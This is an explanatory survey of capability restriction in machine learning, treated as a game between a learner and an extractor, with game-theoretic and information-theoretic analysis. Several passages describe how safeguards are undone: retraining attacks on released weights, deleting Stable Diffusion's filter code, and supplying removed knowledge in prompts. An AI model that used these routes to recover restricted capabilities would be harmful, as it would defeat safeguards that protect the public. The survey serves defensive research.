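# Capability restriction as a game between a learner and an extractor

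## The learner, the extractor and the knowledge at stake

Capability restriction means training or editing a machine learning system so that it stays useful for its intended work but does not hand certain knowledge to the people who use it. The knowledge may be a fact about one person, such as a shopper's age, or a skill, such as breaking into software. Researchers in privacy, algorithmic fairness and AI safety have all worked on versions of this problem, and many of them describe it as a game with two players. The *learner* trains, edits or releases the system and wants it both useful and restricted. The *extractor* sees the result and tries to recover the restricted knowledge. (Papers also call the learner an encoder, defender or unlearner, and the extractor an adversary, attacker or auditor.)

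The problem is hard because the extractor can react to the learner's choice. A learner who tests a system against one familiar attack finds out little about how it will fare against someone who studies the system and then picks an attack to suit it. The theory therefore measures the learner's choice against the extractor's *best response*, the most successful strategy against that choice. The question is how far a learner can bound a system's knowledge by that standard, and what must be true of the extractor for the bound to hold.

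### Biographies, professions and gender

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) set up a small version of the contest using professional biographies, each labelled with the subject's profession and gender. The learner wanted a language model that could identify the profession from a biography but would be no help to anyone trying to classify people by gender. Gender classification was a convenient stand-in for the real worry, such as a government using text to pick out members of a religious minority.

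Four variables are enough to describe this case and most of the theory. The *input* X is the text of a biography. The *target task* Y is what the system must still predict well, here the profession. The *sensitive attribute* A is what the learner wants to keep from the extractor, here the gender. The *representation* Z is the list of numbers the model computes from X, which later steps use in place of the text.

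An obvious first move for the learner is to delete A from the data. Henderson and colleagues replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", but for experimental reasons. With the pronouns in place, even a randomly initialised network needed only ten examples to identify gender more than 90% of the time, so a pretrained model had almost no head start for the learner to remove. After the replacement, gender could still be learned from the remaining words. Edwards and Storkey (2015) had made the general point in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that if the sensitive variable depends at all on the other variables, information about it can leak back into decisions after someone removes the variable.

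### Three things an extractor may hold

What the extractor can do depends heavily on what the learner has released. The learner may release the representation of a single input, the system's answers, or the system's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

Suppose first that the extractor holds only a representation. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shopper who agrees to share her purchase history with an advertiser but wants to keep her age private. She sends a processed version of the history, Z, and the extractor has to guess her age, A, from it. The extractor did not choose the input and sees Z only once.

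The extractor has more options when it can get answers from the model through a chatbot or a programming interface (API), because it chooses the inputs, reads the outputs, and can rephrase and ask again. But the learner still runs the system. Henderson and colleagues point out that a company that offers a model only through an API can watch for abuse and cut off a user at any time, if it is willing to pay for the monitoring.

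An extractor with the weights can compute any representation and any answer without being monitored, and can also change the model. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found they could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The more general threat is a *retraining attack*, in which the extractor trains the released weights further to restore a restricted capability. Henderson and colleagues tried this on the biographies, giving the extractor 50 attempts to find good training settings. One of the defences they tested was Edwards and Storkey's censoring method, which adjusts the representation until an opposing network cannot predict A from it. Against an extractor who could retrain the model, censoring made no apparent difference to how well the model learned to identify gender. So a defence designed for Z can fail completely once the extractor has the weights,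 though the evidence here is one experiment with a very small language model.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights within days, by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skill. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. On the same test, the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% and an open model from the rival company DeepSeek scored 85.7%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

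The cuts had a real but modest effect on these scores, removing about a sixth of the improvement over K3. In the game, the DeepSeek model is an *outside option*, a way to get the capability without attacking the restricted system. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid advancing what open models can do in this area, and a score below DeepSeek's fits that aim. But the scores describe the model as Moonshot trained it. An extractor's best response would be to start from the published weights and add the missing material back, and Moonshot cannot recall the files or update their safeguards after people have downloaded them.

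In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text on biology that could help with weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study held against an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Keeping a fact out of the weights limits what the model contributes, but a person who finds the fact elsewhere can still use the model to work with it.

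The knowledge at stake also differs between these settings. In the shopper's case, A is a fact about one input, and the extractor's guess is right or wrong. In Moonshot's case, the restricted knowledge is a skill, which no column of the data records. Most theorems in this field concern a representation and a fact about its input, while capability restriction, as AI developers practise it, mostly concerns answers and weights. A proof that Z hides the gender of a biography's subject does not prove that the model behind Z cannot quickly learn to detect gender, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

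### A two-bit example

The representation setting is still the right place to start, because there we can calculate exactly what a release gives away. Let Y and A be bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree with probability 0.8. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have probability 0.4 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 0.1 each. The input X is the whole pair (Y, A). The learner wants other people to know Y but wants to keep A from the extractor.

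If the learner releases nothing, the extractor guesses A correctly half the time. If the learner releases X, the extractor can read A directly and is always right. If the learner deletes the sensitive column and releases only Y, the extractor's best response is to guess that A equals Y, which is right 80% of the time. Deleting the column therefore still leaves the extractor with 30 of the 50 percentage points it could gain over a coin flip. The learner can reduce that gain by adding noise to Y, but this makes Y less useful. The section on tradeoff curves shows how much usefulness is lost for a given reduction.

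*Leakage* is how much better the extractor does with the released object than without it, and its size depends on the measure used. Accuracy is one measure, but Zhao and colleagues prefer the attribute inference advantage, which is the difference between how often the extractor guesses 1 when A is 1 and how often it guesses 1 when A is 0. For the release of Y alone, the advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They prefer it because accuracy is misleading when most people have the same value of the attribute. If 95% of people do, an extractor that always guesses that value is right 95% of the time without learning anything about anyone.

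The theory relies most on measures from information theory, and it needs only a few of them.

*Entropy*, H(A), is the uncertainty about A before anyone sees anything. The formula is H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a). For example, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

*Conditional entropy*, H(A | Z), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after someone sees Z. In the example, H(A | X) = 0, because X contains A. When the learner releases only Y, the extractor sees one value of A as 80% likely and the other as 20% likely, so H(A | Y) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

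*Mutual information*, I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z), is how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero only when A and Z are independent, in which case Z does not help in guessing A. Releasing Y alone gives I(A; Y) ≈ 0.28 bits.

| What the learner releases | Best accuracy on Y | Best accuracy on A | Uncertainty left about A | Information about A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
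| Y only | 100% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| X = (Y, A) | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Conditional entropy also gives a lower bound on the extractor's error. Zhao and colleagues proved that if H bits of uncertainty about a binary A remain after the release, any guess based on the release alone is wrong with probability at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)). When Y alone is released, this bound is about 12%. The best guess is wrong 20% of the time, so the bound is fairly loose here.

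### What processing can and cannot do

The learner computes Z from X, perhaps with random noise that is independent of A. Theorists write this as the chain A → X → Z, meaning that Z depends on A only through X, so someone who already knew X would learn nothing more about A from Z.

For any such chain, I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X). This is the *data processing inequality*, and the intuition is that processing can lose information but cannot create it. The proof is short. Along the lines of lecture notes from the University of Houston (2014), write the information that X and Z together give about A in two ways:

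I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z)

I(A; Z | X) is zero because of the chain, and I(A; X | Z) cannot be negative, so I(A; X) is at least as large as I(A; Z).

The inequality helps the learner because it applies to the extractor too. Whatever guess the extractor computes from Z is just more processing, so it cannot contain more information about A than Z does. A learner who makes I(A; Z) small has therefore limited every extractor who works from Z, including ones with methods nobody has thought of yet. The same inequality applies to Y, however, and processing that destroys information about A may destroy information about Y as well. Zhao and colleagues state the learner's room for manoeuvre as a pair of ranges:

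H(A | X) ≤ H(A | Z) ≤ H(A)

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | Z) ≤ H(Y)

The learner wants a Z that maximizes uncertainty about A and minimizes uncertainty about Y. When A and Y are correlated, as in the two-bit example, no Z does both.

A one-to-one function of X has exactly as much mutual information with any other variable as X itself, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Scrambling the data with a known, reversible code might therefore defeat an extractor that makes little effort, but it would leave the mutual information unchanged. Measures of this kind count what someone could recover in principle and ignore the work involved, which is the main reason they are poorly suited to weights.

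The other limitation is that Zhao and colleagues assume the extractor sees nothing relevant except Z. Suppose the learner in the two-bit example releases a single bit that is 1 when Y and A agree and 0 when they differ. Whatever the value of A, this bit is 1 with probability 0.8, so it contains no information about A. But an extractor who knows Y can combine it with the released bit and recover A every time. The assumption rules this out, but it is a strong one to make about an extractor such as an advertiser.

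### Where the games came from

The first explicit games were about mobile phones. *Protecting Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) considers a person who wants a location-based service without revealing her exact position. Her phone sends a false location, drawn at random according to a rule that she picks, and she limits how much worse the service may get. The extractor knows both the rule and her habits, and guesses where she really is. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. It is also zero-sum, because her privacy is defined as the extractor's error. Her true location is both the input and the secret. *Privacy Games* (Shokri, 2014) extends the approach to other kinds of personal data. The user instead fixes the privacy she requires and gives up as little usefulness as possible, so the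 game is no longer zero-sum.

In 2015, Edwards and Storkey used neural networks for both sides. One network computes the representation, another tries to predict the sensitive attribute from it, and the two train against each other. They used this method to predict income from census data while hiding gender, and to remove printed text from photographs of faces. They trace the idea of training against a predictor to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Their immediate inspiration was domain adaptation, where researchers train a representation so that nobody can tell from it which of two sources the data came from.

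With language models, the learner was now releasing the model itself. Meta shared its Llama model only with people who accepted its terms, but the weights leaked online anyway. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a learner should plan for everyone eventually having the weights. They proposed *task blocking*, which means training the model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes the extractor at least as many resources as starting from scratch. The extractor may well succeed eventually, but the learner still wins if the released model was no help.

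## Who moves first and why it matters

In both task blocking and the location game, the learner moves first. Other games in this literature have both players choose at once, or take turns. In the simplest example below, the order of moves determines whether the extractor always wins or does no better than a coin flip.

### The learner's problem

Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, considers someone who wants to obscure the faces in her pictures before posting them, with as little damage to the pictures as possible. Write u for the settings of her filter, which are the learner's choice, and v for the settings of the extractor's predictor. The learner's problem is then

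min_u [ T(u) + λ max_v S(u, v) ]

T(u) is the *task loss*, the error that remains when an honest analyst makes the best possible use of the filtered data. S(u, v) is the extractor's success in predicting A. The inner maximum is the extractor's best response, which changes whenever u changes. The weight λ sets how much task loss the learner will accept for a given reduction in the extractor's success. (Hamm attaches the weight to the task loss instead, which comes to the same thing.)

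Without the task loss, the problem would be trivial, because a filter that always outputs zeros reveals nothing. In the two-bit example, let T be the error rate on Y and S the accuracy on A. Releasing Y alone gives the learner a total loss of 0 + 0.8λ, and releasing nothing gives 0.5 + 0.5λ, so releasing Y alone is better than releasing nothing when λ is below 5/3. The learner has to choose λ, the weight on secrecy, because no theorem determines it.

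When the players choose u and v, the learner's total loss is J(u, v) = T(u) + λS(u, v). The learner wants to minimize J and the extractor wants to maximize it. The game is zero-sum, since the extractor can affect J only through S.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other stays put. For every u and v,

J(u*, v) ≤ J(u*, v*) ≤ J(u, v*)

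The *minimax value* is min_u max_v J(u, v), the lowest loss the learner can guarantee when the extractor gives its best response. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* of this game is a pair of choices that attains the minimax value. For every u and v,

J(u*, v) ≤ J(u*, v*) ≤ max_v′ J(u, v′)

Both definitions require the extractor to give a best response, but they differ in how the learner evaluates an alternative model u. For a Nash equilibrium, the learner evaluates u against the extractor's current predictor, whereas for a Stackelberg equilibrium it evaluates u against the predictor the extractor would build for u. A learner about to release a model needs the Stackelberg evaluation. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, complain that most earlier work on this kind of training used Nash equilibria, even though one player moves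 first in most of the applications.

### When the order does not matter

Whatever the loss function, the learner does at least as well by moving second as by moving first:

max_v min_u J(u, v) ≤ min_u max_v J(u, v)

For any u and v, the smallest loss the learner could get against v is at most J(u, v), and the largest loss the extractor could cause against u is at least J(u, v). The first loss is therefore at most the second for every u and v. This includes the v that maximizes the first and the u that minimizes the second, so max_v min_u J(u, v) ≤ min_u max_v J(u, v).

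Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives conditions under which the minimax and maximin values of J are equal. In its usual modern form, the theorem requires J to be convex in u and concave in v, and each player's set of choices to be convex, closed and bounded. Convexity in u means that the loss from a weighted average of two of the learner's choices is at most the same weighted average of their losses. Concavity in v reverses this inequality for the extractor's choices. Sion relaxed these conditions in 1958 but still required weaker forms of convexity and concavity. When the theorem applies, a Nash equilibrium exists and is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the learner does no worse by revealing its choice first. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover most of the systems that developers want to restrict.

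The inequality also assumes that neither player's choice changes the other's options, but a learner who offers an API instead of weights does take an option away from the extractor. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives a small example. The learner picks u and the extractor picks v, both between −1 and 1, and u + v must be at or below zero. The loss is u² + v + 1. If the learner goes first, it picks u = 1/2, which limits v to at most −1/2, and the loss is 3/4. If the extractor goes first, it picks v = 1, which leaves the learner only u = −1, and the loss is 3, so the learner does much better by going first.

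### The flip game

Suppose A is a fair coin flip. The learner must release either A or 1 − A, and the extractor must read the signal either straight or inverted. The extractor wins if its reading equals A.

| What each player knows | How often the extractor wins |
| --- | --- |
| The extractor sees which code the learner chose | 100% |
| Both choose at random without seeing the other's choice | 50% |
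| The learner sees how the extractor will read the signal | 0% |

If neither player can randomise, the two sides of the inequality are 0 and 1, the largest possible gap. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by switching. Randomising closes the gap. If the learner inverts with probability p and the extractor knows p but not the outcome, the extractor's best success rate is the larger of p and 1 − p. The learner minimises this by setting p = 1/2.

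The same device appears in cryptography. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which each participant tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce a secret bit or its opposite. The choice is *visible* if the attacker learns how the coin landed and *hidden* otherwise. An attacker who knows the result of the toss can work out the bit from either announcement, so a visible choice leaks everything, while a hidden one leaks nothing. In an ordinary game, the payoff from a random choice is the average of the payoffs from its options, but the leakage from a hidden choice can be lower than the average. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) showed that zero-sum games of this kind still have a Nash equilibrium.

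The coin works as a secret key, because only someone who knows how it landed can recover A from the signal. The key helps the learner by lowering the extractor's success rate from 100% to 50%.

A learner who publishes weights cannot keep a key secret. The learner may well have made random choices during training, but the weights contain their results. An extractor who cannot interpret the weights can still run the model on one input for which A is known and see which way round the signal comes out. Jin and colleagues point out that the order of play stops mattering for any continuous loss on closed and bounded sets when players may randomise. That theorem assumes the second player knows only the probabilities of the first player's choices, whereas an extractor with the weights also has the outcome.

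Fresh randomness can still help a learner who releases only a representation. For example, a phone can draw new noise for every message and keep each draw secret, even if everyone knows the rule it follows. Alvim and colleagues also found that randomising a choice can help even if the attacker later discovers it, provided the attacker has to commit to an attack first. A company that runs its own model can meet this condition by picking a defence at random after each query arrives, but someone with a copy of the weights can inspect the defence before choosing an attack.

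### Taking turns

In the flip game, the players never reach an equilibrium by taking turns responding to each other's latest move. Suppose the learner releases A and the extractor reads it as is. The learner switches to 1 − A, the extractor starts inverting, the learner switches back to A, and the extractor goes back to reading it as is. These four moves return both players to where they started, and the cycle repeats.

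Smaller steps do not bring the players to equilibrium. Let the learner invert with probability 1/2 + u and the extractor with probability 1/2 + v. The extractor's success rate is then 1/2 + 2uv, and the equilibrium is at u = v = 0. Suppose both players use *gradient descent-ascent*, in which the learner takes a small step in the direction that lowers this rate fastest and the extractor takes one in the direction that raises it fastest. The learner moves u in proportion to −v, and the extractor moves v in proportion to u. Each joint step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, so (u, v) circles the equilibrium. With steps of size η, its squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² each time, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

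Over a full cycle of the turn-taking version, the extractor wins half the time, just as in the mixed equilibrium. But the learner releases only one of the codes from that cycle, and an extractor who sees that code wins every time. A training record in which the extractor does no better than chance on average is therefore weak evidence about the final model. Real networks can cycle too, as the section on neural extractors describes.

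The average can also converge to the wrong value. In Goktas and Greenwald's example, a learner who always responds to the extractor's latest move, and ignores how its own choice affects the extractor's options, alternates between u and −u forever. The average is u = 0, which gives a loss of 1, although a loss of 3/4 is possible. If the learner instead follows the slope of the worst-case loss, u² − u + 1, the average is the correct u = 1/2.

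### What exists without convexity

Jin and colleagues use the loss sin(u + v) to show that a smooth game may have no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices. For any v, the learner can choose u to bring the loss down to −1, and for any u, the extractor can choose v to bring it up to 1, so at every pair of choices at least one of them would gain by switching.

A Stackelberg equilibrium, which Jin and colleagues call a *global minimax point*, is much easier to guarantee. It exists whenever the loss is continuous and both sets of choices are *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. For each u, let φ(u) = max_v J(u, v) be the loss after the extractor's best response. This function is also continuous, so it has a minimum on the learner's compact set of choices. The learner therefore always has a best release, though it may not be a good one. If the extractor can vary v over a full cycle of the sine wave,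 φ(u) is 1 for every u, so all of the learner's options are equally bad.

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Jin and colleagues therefore defined a local version. At a *local minimax point*, the extractor cannot gain by a small change to v, and the learner cannot gain by a small change to u once the extractor has made a small change in reply. The extractor's reply may be larger than the learner's move, as long as both shrink to zero together.

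One of their examples is the loss −u² + 5uv − v² at the point u = v = 0. This point is not even a local Nash equilibrium, because if v stays at 0 the loss is −u², and the learner can lower it by moving in either direction. But the extractor's best response to u is v = 5u/2, which makes the loss 21u²/4, so the learner does best to stay at u = 0. A learner who ignored that response would move away from the best choice.

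Gradient descent-ascent can find a local minimax point if the extractor learns faster than the learner. In this example, players who start near zero and take very small steps converge to zero if the extractor's steps are larger than the learner's, circle it if the steps are equal, and drift away if the learner's are larger. More generally, Jin and colleagues proved that as the extractor becomes arbitrarily faster than the learner, the stable resting points of the process are, in the limit, exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in one of the extractor's directions. For any fixed ratio of speeds, the two sets can differ.

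*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) later added a requirement that the extractor's reply be no larger than a fixed multiple of the learner's move. This requirement led to tests for local optimality that also work when the loss has corners or the players face constraints.

Local minimax points have two serious drawbacks for a learner who wants a guarantee. They may not exist, and the learner's true optimum may not be one of them. For example, if the loss is 0.2uv − cos v, with u between −1 and 1 and v between −2π and 2π, the learner's best choice is u = 0. The extractor then has two equally good responses, v = π and v = −π. Moving u in either direction raises the loss at one of them and lowers it at the other, so a learner who trains against only one response will move away from the optimum.

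The other drawback is that the definition only allows for small changes by the extractor. A real extractor can discard the predictor that the learner trained against and build a different one, so even when training converges, the result does not bound what a new extractor can do. Jin and colleagues show a stronger guarantee for a learner that can find, before every step, a nearly best response from among all of the extractor's options. The learner's steps then lead to a point where φ is nearly flat, with an error that depends on how close to best those responses were. Finding such responses is easy for some kinds of extractor, but usually not for a neural network.

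### Shokri's privacy game

The learner can solve the game in Shokri's *Privacy Games* exactly. It is a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, in which the secret is first drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. The learner here is the user, whose rule p(o|s) gives the probability that she sends the signal o when her secret is s. The extractor sees o and guesses ŝ with probability q(ŝ|o).

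The game has three more quantities. The prior π(s) is the probability of secret s before the user sends anything. The cost c(o, s) is how much worse the service becomes when she sends o in place of s. The distance d(ŝ, s) is how wrong the guess ŝ is when the secret is s. Shokri lets the user define this distance, because some wrong guesses may bother her almost as much as a correct one.

The extractor's best response to p is the q that minimises its expected error:

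minimise Σ π(s) p(o|s) q(ŝ|o) d(ŝ, s) over all s, o and ŝ

The only constraints are that the probabilities q(ŝ|o) are not negative and add up to 1 for each o. The objective and the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed weights, so this is a *linear program*, which computers can solve reliably even with many thousands of unknowns.

The user wants the cheapest rule that keeps the extractor's expected error at or above a level d_min. This looks circular, since her best p depends on q and the extractor's best q depends on p. Shokri removes the circularity by noticing that the extractor has no need to randomise. Once it has seen o, a random guess has an expected error equal to an average over single guesses, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. So the user only has to protect herself against each single guess. Her problem becomes a linear program as well:

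minimise Σ π(s) p(o|s) c(o, s) over all s and o, subject to

Σ_s π(s) p(o|s) d(ŝ, s) ≥ x(o) for every signal o and every guess ŝ

Σ_o x(o) ≥ d_min

together with the usual conditions that make p a probability distribution. The extra unknown x(o) stands for the error that the best guess leaves after the signal o, weighted by how often o occurs. The constraints on x(o) take the place of the extractor.

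Suppose the secret is a fair bit, and both c and d are 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. If the user wants the extractor to be wrong at least 20% of the time, she minimises her expected c by sending the wrong bit 20% of the time. She cannot send it less often, because the extractor could always guess the bit it receives and would then be wrong only as often as she sends the wrong one. As in the flip game, the user randomises between the bit and its opposite. Here the extractor knows the odds but does not see the draw.

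The solution guarantees that every method of inference has an expected error of at least d_min, however much computation it uses, and that no rule that loses less utility achieves this. Few results about neural networks are as strong. But the guarantee depends on the prior and covers only a single release. It doesn't cover an extractor who learned the secret in some other way, and Shokri accepts that no rule can help there. The prior also limits how high d_min can be set, since an extractor can always ignore the signal and make the best guess from the prior alone.

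Shokri tested the method on the location records of ten people in Lausanne, over an area of 15 by 8 kilometres divided into 300 cells, so the rule p has 90,000 entries. A common attack that guesses a location according to the updated probabilities made larger errors than the best response did, so a user who tested her rule only against that attack would have overestimated her privacy.

He also tested extractors who knew more about where people lived and worked than the prior assumed. As expected, they made smaller errors. Rules based on *differential privacy* were more robust to this extra knowledge. Differential privacy limits how much more likely a signal can be under one secret than under a similar one, and it does not use a prior. A user can add this limit to the same linear program. In the experiments, the combined rule protected her as well as the better of the two separate rules, and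 lost no more utility than the one that lost the most.

### An extractor with costs

So far the extractor has attacked for free. In practice it has to pay for data, computation and skilled people, and it may decide that the knowledge is not worth the price. This makes the game *general-sum*, meaning that one player's loss need not be the other's gain. The learner's payoff is U_L(u, v) and the extractor's is U_E(u, v). The extractor chooses v to maximise U_E given u, and the learner chooses u to maximise U_L given that response. This is a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it, and the same form appears when a learner trains weights against simulated retraining attacks. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) gives the standard reason for letting the defender go first, which is that defences tend to stay the same after deployment and attackers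 can take their time studying them.

In a general-sum game, two responses that are equally good for the extractor may not be equally bad for the learner, as they would be in a zero-sum game. A *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium makes the optimistic assumption that the extractor breaks ties in the learner's favour, and a *weak* one assumes the opposite. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that in games with finitely many choices and randomly drawn payoffs, the learner's best commitment under the optimistic assumption is unique with probability one. If that commitment is a fixed choice, the extractor has no tie to break, but if it involves randomising, the extractor has another response that is just as good for itself and worse for the learner. A learner who publishes a single set of weights has made a fixed choice, so ties should rarely matter. They are a bigger concern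 for a learner who randomises its defences behind an API.

Models with attack costs usually let the extractor choose an amount of effort, a. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a study of mobile networks, the attacker picks the most rewarding route into the system and receives aΘ − g(a), where Θ is the return per unit of effort on that route and g(a) is the cost of effort, which rises at an increasing rate. Reinforcing one route may send the attacker down another. Whether the defender can deter an attack depends on the cost of the first small amount of effort. If g(a) = a²/2, that cost is almost zero, and the attacker sets a = Θ. The defender can then make attacks smaller but cannot stop them while any route has a positive return.

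Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use a cost that does allow deterrence. An attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw in an AI system. The attacker finds flaws at a rate of r per unit of effort, and the defender at rate m. If the attacker gets there first, it gains b per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ on average. Each unit of effort costs c, so the attacker's payoff is

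(b/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The fraction is the probability that the attacker wins the race. Each additional unit of effort raises this probability by less than the one before, so the attacker always has exactly one best response. That response is zero effort whenever mμ ≥ br/c.

With b = 8, r = 1, c = 2 and μ = 1, the attacker's best effort is 1 when m = 1, and it wins half the time. If the defender raises m to 4, the best effort falls to 0. Raising μ to 4 while keeping m at 1 has the same effect. But a stronger defence can also increase effort. Raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort from 0.75 to 1, even though its chance of success drops from 75% to 50%. A defender who judged the defence by the number of attempts would think it was getting worse.

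The defender in this model minimises its spending plus its expected loss. Suppose μ is fixed, the defender loses L per unit of time while the system is compromised, and the existing defences do not already deter the attacker. The defender then pays for full deterrence only if an extra unit of m costs no more than Lc/(2br), and tolerates some attacks if it costs more.

The cut-off can be sharper when adding noise takes a fixed amount of effort. Pawlick and Zhu (2016), in *A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data*, reverse Shokri's order of play. A company that collects data first promises to add a certain amount of noise, and its users then decide whether to add their own. Because adding even a little noise takes users some time and trouble, they add none once the company's promise is strong enough. The company can gain from such a promise when adding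 noise is a lot of trouble for users.

Moving first therefore has an advantage that it lacks in the flip game. An extractor that can see the defence knows what it has to beat, but it may also see that an attack would not be worthwhile. This advantage is smaller for published weights than for Majumdar and Chavan's system, because the learner cannot repair downloaded copies. In their formula, μ would be close to zero, and no realistic m would be enough. The learner could then only raise c, the cost of the extractor's effort.

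Deterrence also depends on facts about the extractor that the learner can only estimate. The deterrence threshold changes with b, which depends on the extractor's outside option. If the capability is worth twice as much to the extractor as the learner believed, the defences need to reach twice the level of mμ. A zero-sum bound on leakage holds whatever the extractor's motives are, because it already assumes the most damaging response.

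## How strong the extractor is assumed to be

A zero-sum bound holds against the most damaging response, but the learner has to decide what counts as damage and which methods the extractor could use. These assumptions about the extractor determine what leakage means, so the same release can look safe under one set and dangerous under another.

### An unlimited extractor with log loss

Suppose the extractor can compute any function of Z and knows the joint distribution of A and Z. It answers with probabilities instead of a single guess. If it sees z and gives probability q(a|z) to the true value a, its *log loss* is −log₂ q(a|z). The loss is 0.32 bits if it gives the true value a probability of 80%, and 6.6 bits if it gives it 1%, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Neural network classifiers usually train on this loss, also known as cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues first write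 their game in terms of error rates, then switch to log loss because minimising the number of errors is NP-hard even for linear predictors.

Let P(a|z) be the true probability of a given z. The extractor's average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(A | Z) + average over z of D(P(·|z) ‖ q(·|z))

The second part uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P ‖ q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a)/q(a)), which is the extra loss from answering q when the truth is P. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals P. The extractor therefore does best by reporting the true probabilities, which gives it the lowest loss any method can achieve in this game, H(A | Z). This is the conditional entropy that the first section introduced as remaining uncertainty.

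By the same argument, an honest analyst who predicts Y from Z can bring the log loss down to H(Y | Z). The learner's problem from the previous section then becomes

minimise H(Y | Z) − λ H(A | Z) over the learner's choice of Z

The extractor no longer appears in the problem, just as it no longer appeared in Shokri's linear program. Since H(A) doesn't depend on what the learner releases, the problem is the same as minimising H(Y | Z) + λ I(A; Z).

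In the two-bit example, releasing Y alone gives −0.72λ and releasing nothing gives 1 − λ, so releasing Y is better when λ is below about 3.6. The cut-off was 5/3 when the learner counted errors instead of bits, so a weight chosen for one loss has no particular meaning for another.

When Y and A are correlated, no Z can optimize both terms. If they are the same variable, the objective is (1 − λ) H(A | Z), so the learner should release everything if λ is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1.

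### A guaranteed error rate

A shopper who wants to hide her age probably cares more about how often an advertiser guesses wrong than about bits of entropy. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate for a binary A, from the first section, connects the two. With H* for the value of H(A | Z) at the learner's solution, the bound is

H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

Let Â be the extractor's guess, let p be the probability that it is wrong, and let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. The proof goes through the chain

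H* ≤ H(A | Â) ≤ h(p)

The first inequality follows from data processing. The extractor computes its guess Â from Z, so Â leaves at least as much uncertainty about A as Z does. The second holds because A has only two values, so anyone who knows the guess and whether it was right also knows A. The uncertainty about A given the guess is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the guess was right.

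The result, H* ≤ h(p), is the binary case of *Fano's inequality*. To bound p, we have to invert h, and the inverse has no simple formula. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the simpler and smaller expression above, which gives a much weaker bound. At H* = 0.9 bits, their formula guarantees an error rate of 0.9 / (2 log₂ 6.67) ≈ 0.16, while Fano's inequality guarantees 0.32, because h(0.32) ≈ 0.9. In the two-bit example, the simplification accounts for the whole gap between the bound of 12% and the true error of 20%, since Fano's inequality gives exactly 20%. A learner who can invert h numerically has no reason to use the weaker bound.

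Both versions bound an average over people, so they can hold even when some people have no protection. Suppose Z reveals A completely for one person in ten and nothing about the others. H* is again 0.9 bits, and the extractor is wrong 45% of the time, well above the guaranteed 32%.

Both also rest on the premise from the first section that the extractor has no side information about A.

The learner also needs to know H*, which is hard to determine. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from the log loss of the best extractor they trained. No extractor's true average loss can be lower than H*, so this estimate tends to be too high, and a poorly trained extractor makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. In their experiments on census records and photographs of faces, the measured error rates stayed above the computed bounds for every method that learned a representation. This is mildly reassuring,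 but poorly trained extractors would raise both the error rates and the bounds.

### Best guesses and the losses in between

An extractor with one attempt at a password is scored only on whether its guess is right, not on the probabilities it assigned. The natural measure is therefore *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The extractor's best response is to guess the most likely value after seeing z, which gives an accuracy of Σ_z max_a P(a, z).

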